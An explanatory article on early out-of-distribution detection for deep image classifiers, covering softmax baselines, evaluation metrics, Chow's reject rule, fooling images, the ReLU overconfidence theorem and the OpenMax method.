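# Early out-of-distribution detection algorithms for deep neural networks and how they were developed

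## What does it mean to detect an out-of-distribution input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", because those are its only labels. Such a model assumes that no classes exist beyond those in its training data, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption. An OOD detector drops this assumption. It computes a score for each input, and a low score is a reason to set the classifier's answer aside or to pass the picture to a person.

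### From an image to a predicted class

A computer represents a colour photograph of a truck, 32 pixels on each side, as a list of 3,072 numbers, three brightness values per pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The values in the hidden layers are the network's features, though researchers usually reserve the word for those in the last hidden layer, the penultimate layer of the network, which may hold a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training tends to give pictures of the same class similar features.

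A final set of weights turns the features into logits, one raw score per class. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ over $C$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}}.$$

Suppose a three-class network gives the truck photograph logits of 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 4 for "truck". The exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 4%, 11% and 84%. The predicted class is "truck".

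A picture of an aeroplane also gets three logits, and its three probabilities also add up to one. A probability of 84% for "truck" therefore compares trucks only with cats and dogs, and leaves open whether the picture shows any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that uncertainty about the label is a different quantity from uncertainty about where the input came from. A classifier can label an aeroplane confidently if the picture contains the features that separate cats from dogs, and can be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous picture of a cat.

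Most early detectors start from the classifier, since a trained network supplies features, logits and probabilities with almost no extra computation. Detectors that work on a trained network without retraining it are called post-hoc. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, still sort these detectors by whether they use the output layer, the features, or both.

### The formal task

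Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, state the problem with two probability distributions. The training images come from a distribution P, and an image from P is in-distribution (ID). A different distribution Q produces the OOD images. At test time the two kinds arrive mixed together, and the detector has to work out from the image alone which distribution produced it. It does so with a detection score s(x) and a threshold λ:

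- if s(x) ≥ λ, accept x as in-distribution;
- if s(x) < λ, reject x as out-of-distribution.

If the detector accepts an image, the classifier's usual prediction is kept. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) also uses this form, in which a higher score means that the input is more like the training data. Valdenegro-Toro's score is higher for unfamiliar inputs, but changing the sign converts one convention into the other.

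Q is harder to sample than P. The training set is a large sample of P, but nobody who installs a classifier has a representative sample of everything else. Liang and colleagues require only that P and Q be distinct, so the two can overlap, and no score can correctly label every image in the overlap as in-distribution or OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no exact definition in earlier work and proposed a stricter one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares nearly 40 methods on common tests. Under their definition, Q counts as OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of Q's probability and practically none of P's.

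The regions in that definition consist of images paired with their labels. A car is OOD for a dataset of animals because a picture of a car labeled "car" has zero probability under that dataset's distribution. An OOD input may still be impossible to recognize from the image alone. If a new class looked exactly like a known class, its members would be OOD, but no detector could tell the two classes apart.

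### New classes and changed conditions

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, in which the set of classes changes, from covariate shift, in which the input's appearance changes but its correct label stays the same. For a truck classifier, a tram would be an example of semantic shift, and a truck in fog would be an example of covariate shift. The survey dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017.

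Mainstream OOD detection aims to detect only semantic shift, because a classifier can and should still label the foggy truck correctly but has no correct label for the tram. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, and *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule.

The rule has exceptions. Yang and colleagues suggest asking which inputs a model cannot handle, or which its makers do not want it to handle. A medical classifier approved for one type of scanner might sensibly reject images from another, even when they show a disease it was trained to recognize. Under Valdenegro-Toro's still broader definition, dogs of a breed missing from the training set count as OOD if they look different enough. Flagging the same picture can therefore be correct under one definition and a false alarm under another, so a reported result means little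 unless the reader knows which definition the experiment used.

### The datasets, and how far is far

In practice researchers rarely have P and Q, so they train on one public dataset, which they treat as ID, and use images from other datasets as OOD. Papers tend to use the same few datasets.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale; 60,000 training and 10,000 test images |
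| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplane, bird and truck; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format and size, with 100 classes that are disjoint from CIFAR-10's |
| SVHN | House numbers in 32 × 32 colour images, with the ten digits as classes |
| LSUN | Photographs of scenes; the test set has 10,000 images of ten kinds of scene |
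| TinyImageNet | A 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, often cropped or shrunk to 32 × 32 to match CIFAR |
| ImageNet | In its usual form (ImageNet-1K), about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |

Later checks found faults in several of the test sets built from these, but most of the early evidence rests on them.

Some pairings are much harder than others. CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class and CIFAR-100 has "pickup truck", so a CIFAR-10 network that must reject CIFAR-100 is tested on pictures close to its own classes. Such inputs are called near-OOD. House numbers are far-OOD for the same network because they differ from its training images in subject and in simple properties such as colour and texture. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues puts CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet in the near group, and MNIST, SVHN, a set of textures and a set of places in the far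 group. Lee and Kang still used this grouping in October 2026.

The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly a convention. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not draw the line by subject matter, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder for ImageNet networks partly because it was defined that way. The same dataset can also be classified differently in different sources. iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife and plant photographs, is far-OOD for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 but near-OOD in Valdenegro-Toro's table, which draws on the benchmark's earlier version.

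### Neighbouring problems

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting misclassified inputs and detecting OOD inputs as separate tasks, although they used the same score for both. Their CIFAR-10 network mislabelled about 5% of the test images, or roughly 500, all of which are in-distribution. A perfect error detector would flag these images, while a perfect OOD detector would accept them, so no single score with a single threshold can be ideal for both tasks.

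Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to force a wrong prediction. Yang and colleagues classify them as covariate shift, since an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel left them to separate work. A detector that does well on photographs of unfamiliar things may still fail on inputs designed to raise its score.

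Open-set recognition is the task most closely related to OOD detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the usual experiment, in which a system is trained on K of a dataset's N classes and tested on all N. It must label the K known classes correctly and also detect the rest. For example, it might learn six of the MNIST digits and have to reject the other four. Papers on OOD detection typically take the unknowns from a different dataset and score detection by itself, though the classifier's accuracy on known classes is not supposed to suffer. Yang and colleagues regard the two tasks as the same underlying problem, usually tested in different ways. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish them more sharply by confining open-set recognition to new classes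 within the same domain.

### Measuring a detector

Any threshold λ accepts some OOD images and rejects some familiar ones. Raising λ rejects more of both, so a metric must either measure errors at a fixed point on this trade-off or average over it.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. For example, if a test has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, and a threshold that accepts 950 of the ID images also accepts 347 of the OOD images, the FPR95 is 347/1,000, or 34.7%. Liang and colleagues reported this figure for a simple softmax-based detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet pictures as the OOD inputs.

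AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold λ varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on how far apart they are. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the ID and OOD scores and the other leaves almost none. With the narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold misclassifies some inputs.

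FPR95 and AUROC don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of a detector's alarms that are correct does. In the balanced test above, the detector rejects 653 OOD images and 50 ID images, so 93% of its alarms are correct. If the same detector runs on 10,000 inputs of which only 100 are OOD, it flags about 65 of the OOD inputs and 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms. Only about 12% of its alarms are then correct. Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would still raise 495 false alarms at this setting, and only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarms requires accepting more than 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 doesn't measure how the detector performs there.

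AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does take rarity into account. When OOD inputs are the target, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. The curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends AUPR where OOD inputs are scarce, because AUROC can then look too optimistic. However, AUPR values from different tests are hard to compare, because random guessing gives an AUPR roughly equal to the target class's share of the test inputs. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 tests, this baseline was 33% with ID images as the target and 67% with OOD images. Papers therefore often report both versions, as AUPR-In and AUPR-Out.

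### Two metrics called FPR95

The definition of FPR95 given above counts ID inputs as the "positive" class. Some papers instead count OOD inputs as positive, as is usual in fields where the goal is to find anomalies. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) and OpenOOD v1.5 both do this. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Tajwar and colleagues, who count ID inputs as positive, call this quantity a false negative rate.

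AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD images are treated as the positive class, but FPR95 can differ greatly. Suppose that 940 of 1,000 OOD images score below every ID image and the other 60 score above every ID image. If ID images are the positive class, a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts those 60 OOD images, so FPR95 is 6%. If OOD images are the positive class, the threshold must reject 950 of them. It therefore has to be higher than the scores of ten of the 60, which means it also rejects every ID image, and FPR95 is 100%.

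*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without saying so, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some that never state which class is positive. Both versions were still in use in May 2026, when *What Information Matters?* measured ID inputs wrongly flagged and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* measured OOD inputs wrongly accepted.

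Treating ID as the positive class has a practical advantage when deploying a detector. Developers can set the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs using ID data alone, whereas the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs depends on which OOD inputs they test.

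## Why did deep networks need new detection methods?

Researchers had ways of rejecting unfamiliar inputs decades before deep learning. Some used the classifier's own probabilities, and others used an input's distance from the training data. Both approaches were less reliable with deep image classifiers. Raw images have too many dimensions for the older distance and density estimates, and a network's softmax probability can be close to 100% on an input unlike anything in its training set.

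### Chow's reject rule

A classifier with a reject option may decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how a system's error rate depends on its rejection rate. Under Chow's rule, the classifier rejects an input x when even the most probable class is not probable enough:

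$$\max_i P(i \mid x) < T.$$

The threshold T depends on how much worse an error is than passing the picture to a person. If the most probable class has probability p, an answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. If an error is ten times as bad as passing the picture on, answering is worthwhile only when 1 − p is at most one tenth. T is therefore 90%, and the truck photograph that scored 84% in the earlier example goes to the person. Chow proved that no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer rejections.

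The proof assumes that the probabilities are exactly right. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are only estimates. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. On remote-sensing images of English farmland, their version was more accurate than Chow's at the same rejection rate. However, they tuned the thresholds on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to tune.

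Chow's proof also relies on the closed-set assumption, which is a bigger problem for unfamiliar inputs. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, points out that adding an "unknown" class does not remove the problem, because nobody knows how its members are distributed. Dalitz credits Dubuisson and Masson with separating two reasons for rejection in 1993: an "ambiguity reject" for an input that could belong to several known classes, and a "distance reject" for one that lies far from all of them. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the second kind novelty rejection. Chow's rule rejects ambiguous inputs, so it catches novel ones only when they also look ambiguous.

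### Density, neighbours and one-class boundaries

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of errors in neural networks. Industry hesitated to use these networks at the time because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop proposed estimating the probability density of the training inputs and flagging any new input where that density is low, and demonstrated the method on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

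A common way to estimate a density is to place a small bump, or kernel, on each of the N training points and average them:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k(\lVert x - x_i \rVert).$$

An input close to many training points gets a high value, and an isolated one gets a value near zero. According to Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the width of the bumps matters much more than their exact shape.

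Nearest-neighbour methods use distance directly instead of estimating a density. Dubuisson and Masson rejected an input if its average distance to its k nearest training points was too large. A refinement called the local outlier factor divides an input's distance to its neighbours by the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, so a distance that is normal in a sparse region does not count as suspicious there.

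One-class methods draw a boundary around the training data. Support vector data description finds the smallest sphere that contains a chosen share of the training points, say 95%, and treats everything outside it as an outlier. The one-class support vector machine instead finds the plane that separates most of the points from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. Both methods usually transform the data first, so a sphere or plane in the new space can correspond to a curved boundary around the original data.

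These tools worked reasonably well on short lists of measurements. In *An experimental evaluation of novelty detection methods*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2014) compared four of them on ten datasets and found the nearest-neighbour method competitive overall. Dietterich reports a larger comparison of eight algorithms on 11,888 test sets derived from 19 public datasets. The best performers were nearest neighbours and isolation forest, which splits the data at random and looks for points that end up alone after few splits. The two one-class methods did worst.

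### Why raw pixels defeat them

The farmland classifier of Fumera and colleagues received fifteen numbers per input, whereas a CIFAR image has 3,072. One simple way to estimate a density is to divide the range of each number into ten intervals and count the training examples in each resulting cell. Two numbers give 100 cells, fifteen give 10¹⁵, and 3,072 give 10³⁰⁷², so 50,000 training images would leave almost every cell of a CIFAR estimate empty. Kernel estimates smooth over the gaps, but Dietterich notes that the data they need for a given accuracy still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

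Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Dietterich uses the example of points spread evenly through a ball. In d dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius contains 1 − 0.9ᵈ of the volume, which is 27% for d = 3 and 99.997% for d = 100. In high dimensions, almost all the points therefore lie near the surface, and the distances between pairs cluster around a single value. For two random points in a unit square, the standard deviation of the distance is almost half the average. For two images of 3,072 independent random values between 0 and 1, the typical distance is about 22.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, or 1%, so the nearest neighbour of such an image is hardly nearer than any other.

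Photographs are less extreme than random pixels, because their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and they vary in far fewer independent ways. But pixel distance is also a poor measure of content. Salehi and colleagues observe that shifting a perfect copy of an image by one pixel can produce a large pixel-by-pixel error. Conversely, photos of two different animals against the same snow can be close in pixel space.

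Dietterich advises estimating densities in a learned space, where images with similar content lie close together. Learned representations did help. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) credit deep methods with better results on large collections of images and text. Deep models that estimate the density of whole images were later found to have their own problems. The alternative requiring the least work was to apply Chow's rule to a trained classifier's softmax probabilities.

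### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that trained networks can go badly wrong. They searched for images that would get a high probability for each class from two ordinary networks, a version of LeNet trained on MNIST digits and a version of AlexNet trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Their main search method imitated evolution. For each class, the program stored the image that had received the highest probability so far. At each step it picked one of the stored images, changed it at random and ran the result through the network. If the new image got a higher probability for some class than that class's stored image, it replaced the stored one. The procedure did not reward images for looking like a digit or an animal to a person.

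The team represented the images in two ways. In the direct version, every pixel started as random noise and mutated independently, producing images that looked like television static. In the indirect version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition, so the images looked like abstract patterns. The team also tried gradient ascent, which calculates how changing each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class and adjusts all the pixels to raise that probability.

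Within 50 generations, each run of the direct version produced unrecognizable images that the MNIST network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of the direct version, the median confidence across the classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as natural images. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

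Many of the patterned images contained features of the class the network assigned them. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, which only requires dividing the space of images among the classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be much larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets a high probability however odd it looks. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, might discount such predictions, but in 2014 no such model scaled to ImageNet.

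The team added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, retrained the networks, and ran the evolutionary search again. For ImageNet, the median confidence in the fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For MNIST, retraining made no difference, and after 15 rounds the search still produced new images with 99.99% confidence.

All these images came from a search for high-confidence predictions, so they prove that confident mistakes exist but provide little evidence of how often they occur on images encountered by chance. The experiments also didn't show whether the problem was specific to these networks or more general.

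### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found a general cause of these high-confidence predictions. Most image classifiers of the period used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

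Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number a. The point ax moves outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of each class k is

$$f_k(ax) = a\,m_k + b_k,$$

where $m_k$ and $b_k$ no longer change. If class k has the largest slope $m_k$, its softmax probability is

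$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-a(m_k - m_j) + (b_j - b_k)}}.$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as a increases, so the probability tends to 1.

For example, with two classes and logits of 2a and a, the top softmax probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is 0.73 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 5 and 0.99995 at a = 10. The probability rises even though the ratio of the logits stays the same, because the softmax depends on their difference, which is a.

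The theorem covers almost every direction. The exceptions are rays on which two classes tie for the largest slope. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues expect to be true of any normally trained network. The theorem still holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

So Chow's rule fails here for any threshold below 1, because points far enough along almost any ray will pass it. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number is a common way to make the softmax less extreme, but it only moves the problem farther out. With a divisor of 10, the two-class example still reaches a softmax probability of 0.99995 at a = 100.

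A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training points and decay to zero with distance. Far from all the training points, every logit approaches zero, so the softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and left building a deep network with the same property as an open problem.

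### How much of this applies to real images?

The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit. Scaling up an image's pixel values makes it brighter, but those values are conventionally capped at 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

They measured how far out the effect starts by scaling up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, so most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. But when they clipped the values back to the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence on each of the four networks they tested. The clipped images are unusual because a factor of 8.1 pushes every value above about 0.12 past the maximum of 1, so clipping leaves nearly nine tenths of the values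 at full brightness.

The theorem cannot explain why a CIFAR-10 network confidently labels photographs from another dataset, such as the house numbers in SVHN. Their pixels are in the same range as those of CIFAR-10 pictures, and they do not lie far out along any ray. The explanation by Nguyen and colleagues, that a few discriminating features are enough for a confident label, fits such cases better. The networks are also less confident on these photographs than the theorem might suggest. The table gives the average top probability that Hein and colleagues measured for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with standard training and with their proposed remedy.

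| Test images | Standard training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| The same noise, altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

Under standard training, the network's average confidence on every unfamiliar dataset was well above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty among ten classes, but below its average on CIFAR-10. Using the top probability as a detection score gave an AUROC of 85.0% against SVHN and 85.6% against CIFAR-100. The score therefore helped distinguish CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, but was far from separating the datasets cleanly.

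The remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), adds noise images to the training set. For each image, training searches for the altered version that makes the network most confident, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3, and then adjusts the weights to lower that confidence. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall. Training on noise without the search lowered confidence on unaltered noise but left average confidence on altered noise at 98.5%.

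ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem holds for them. But the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and the share of scaled noise images that got more than 95% confidence after clipping fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Among natural images, confidence on house numbers fell by more than 50 percentage points, while confidence on CIFAR-100, whose pictures most resemble the training data, did not change.

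## How does OpenMax let a network answer "unknown"?

The softmax divides all probability among the known classes, leaving none for anything else. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed OpenMax, a post-hoc replacement for the softmax with one extra output for unknown inputs. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) calls it the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition. OpenMax applies an earlier theory about how far from the training data a classifier can safely assign labels.

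### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues set out the theory in two papers, in 2013 and 2014. They call the region far from every training example open space, and treat any label a classifier assigns there as a risk, because no data support it. To make "far" precise, draw a ball $B_r(x_i)$ of radius r around each training example $x_i$, and one large ball $S_o$ around everything. Open space, as *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) restates the definition, is the large ball without the small ones:

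$$\mathcal{O} = S_o - \bigcup_i B_r(x_i).$$

Let f(x) be positive where the classifier recognises a known class and zero elsewhere. The open space risk is

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

If f is always 0 or 1, this ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space, which is how *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) defines the risk. Suppose the inputs are single measurements, the balls around the training examples cover the range from 0 to 2, and the classifier accepts everything from 0 to 10. The risk is then 8/10, or 80%. Accepting only values from 0 to 2.5 reduces it to 20%. A classifier could keep the risk low by accepting almost nothing, so the theory balances the risk against the training error.

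A linear classifier does badly by this measure because it accepts everything on one side of a plane, however far away. Scheirer and colleagues first addressed this with the 1-vs-set machine, which added a second, parallel plane and accepted only the slab between them, but the slab still extends without limit in the other directions. In 2014 they turned to scores that fall with distance from the training data, which they called compact abating probabilities. Accepting only inputs that score above a threshold keeps the accepted region bounded. In *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), Bendale and Boult proved that weighted sums of such scores keep this property if no weight is negative.

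### From class means to outlier probabilities

The theory doesn't specify which space to measure distance in. Bendale and Boult chose the space of the network's logits rather than pixel space. They call the list of all the logits for an image its activation vector.

The whole activation vector contains information that the largest logit lacks. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not the logit for baseballs. Nguyen and colleagues made their fooling images with a search that raised one class's probability without reproducing this pattern among related classes, so the images' activation vectors tend to lie far from those of real photographs.

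OpenMax first builds a model of each class from the training images that the network classifies correctly. It averages their activation vectors to get a mean activation vector $\mu_j$ for class j, then computes each image's distance from that mean. In an example from Bendale and Boult's released code, *OSDN*, the network correctly classified 1,224 of a class's 1,300 training images, which gives 1,224 distances. OpenMax keeps the 20 largest and fits a Weibull distribution to them.

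Those 20 images are the least typical members of the class that the network still recognises, so they indicate where the class ends. OpenMax uses a Weibull distribution because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the largest values in big samples approaches one of three families, including the Weibull, whatever the shape of the original distribution. Earlier work on predicting when recognition systems fail had also found that their extreme scores follow a Weibull distribution. A bell curve fitted to all 1,224 distances would depend mostly on typical images, which give little information about the edge of the class.

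The fitted curve has a shift $\tau_j$, a scale $\lambda_j$ and a shape $\kappa_j$. For a distance d greater than $\tau_j$, its cumulative distribution function is

$$F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}},$$

and for smaller distances it is zero. OpenMax treats $F_j(d)$ as the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for class j. With a shift of 10, a scale of 5 and a shape of 2, for instance, the outlier probability is 15% at a distance of 12, 63% at 15 and 98% at 20.

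Calling this a probability of being unknown is a modelling choice, since the fit uses no unknown images. $F_j(d)$ estimates the fraction of the class's extreme distances that fall below $d$. About half of the 20 images used for the fit should therefore have an outlier probability above 50%, although the network classified all of them correctly.

### Moving activation to "unknown"

For a new image with logits $v_1, \dots, v_N$, OpenMax works as follows:

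1. Rank the classes by logit and take the α highest, which was ten in the main experiment.
2. For the class j at rank i, compute the distance $d_j$ from the image's activation vector to the class mean $\mu_j$, and from it the outlier probability $F_j(d_j)$.
3. Multiply that class's logit by the weight $\omega_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_j(d_j)$. All other classes have a weight of 1.
4. Give the removed activation to the unknown class, whose logit becomes $\hat v_0 = \sum_j v_j (1 - \omega_j)$.
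5. Apply the softmax to the N + 1 revised logits.
6. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

The factor (α − i)/α makes the correction smaller for lower-ranked classes, because Bendale and Boult expected the distances to be meaningful only for the top few.

The weight in step 3 follows the text of *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, which bases rejection on the Weibull cumulative probability $F_j$, a quantity that rises with distance from the class mean. The printed formula, in line 3 of Algorithm 2, instead has an exponential term equal to $1 - F_j$ where $F_j$ should be. With that formula, the weight tends to 1 as an image moves away from the class mean, so a distant image keeps its whole logit, while a typical training image loses nine tenths of its top logit. The conference version of the paper has the same misprint.

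The released code multiplies each logit by one minus the product of the outlier probability and the rank factor, as in step 3. In 2017, the user singhharmeet started a discussion on the code's web page, *Unable to reproduce the result*, in which two users proposed changing the code to match the paper's formula. A third argued that the formula was wrong, because a class with no chance of being an outlier should keep its logit.

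Suppose a three-class network gives an image logits of 10, 4 and 2. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 99.7%. The table shows what OpenMax does for different outlier probabilities of the top class. It assumes that the other two classes have an outlier probability of zero and, for simplicity, that the rank factor is 1.

| Outlier probability | Revised top logit | "Unknown" logit | Probability of top class | Probability of "unknown" |
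|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 93.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 0.2% | 97.7% |

In this example, "unknown" becomes the most probable class once more than half of the top logit has moved to it. With a rank factor of 0.9, which the formula gives for the first of ten classes, "unknown" would still get a probability of about 94% in the last row.

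OpenMax still needs the threshold ε because it can give the unknown class only activation taken from the known classes. A small object, or one closely related to a known class, may produce low logits in a fairly normal pattern, which leaves OpenMax little activation to move. A single number per image is also convenient for OOD detection. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, from a software library of OOD detectors, uses the unknown class's logit, whose negative serves as a detection score.

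### What the theorem bounds

Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the OpenMax probability of "unknown" limits open space risk. They argued that the outlier probability rises with distance from a class mean, so the known-class scores that OpenMax builds from it fall with that distance, and their earlier theorem about weighted sums applies.

A thresholded softmax has no such limit, as the rays in the proof by Hein and colleagues show. Along those rays, the logits grow without bound and move ever farther from every class mean, so OpenMax's outlier probabilities tend to 1.

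The bound applies only in activation space. A network can give very different images the same logits, so a bounded set of activation vectors may correspond to an enormous variety of images. An unfamiliar photograph with logits typical of a known class passes the test, even if its pixels look nothing like the training images. The theorem also does not estimate how many real unknown images have activation vectors close to a class mean.

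### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a pre-trained AlexNet that classifies about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Their test set had 80,000 images:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes;
- 15,000 photographs from 360 classes that were in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not the 2012 one;
- 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues, 15 for each known class.

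OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold (about 4.3% of the test set) and 9,847 more than the unmodified network (about 12.3%). Its F-measure, which combines correct classifications and errors into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine applied to the same logits.

The combined figures favour OpenMax somewhat because half of the unknown inputs were fooling images, which it handled particularly well. For one fooling image, the softmax gave "hammerhead" 98% and OpenMax gave it 0%. For a photograph of rocks, the softmax gave "baseball" 15% and OpenMax gave it 17%. The fooling images also came from a search that targeted the softmax, and the experiment included no search for images that would fool OpenMax. Bendale and Boult argue that such a search would be harder, because an image would need plausible logits for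 the other 999 classes too.

The tail size, which is the number of distances used in the Weibull fit, controls how strict OpenMax is. A larger tail includes more typical training images, so the outlier probability starts to rise closer to the class mean. In the experiment, OpenMax with larger tails rejected more unknown and fooling images but also more validation images, and the F-measure fell when the tail size exceeded 20. Revising more than ten classes made almost no difference. Bendale and Boult recommend choosing these settings with a sample of unknown images, so in practice the method needs some examples of what it should reject.

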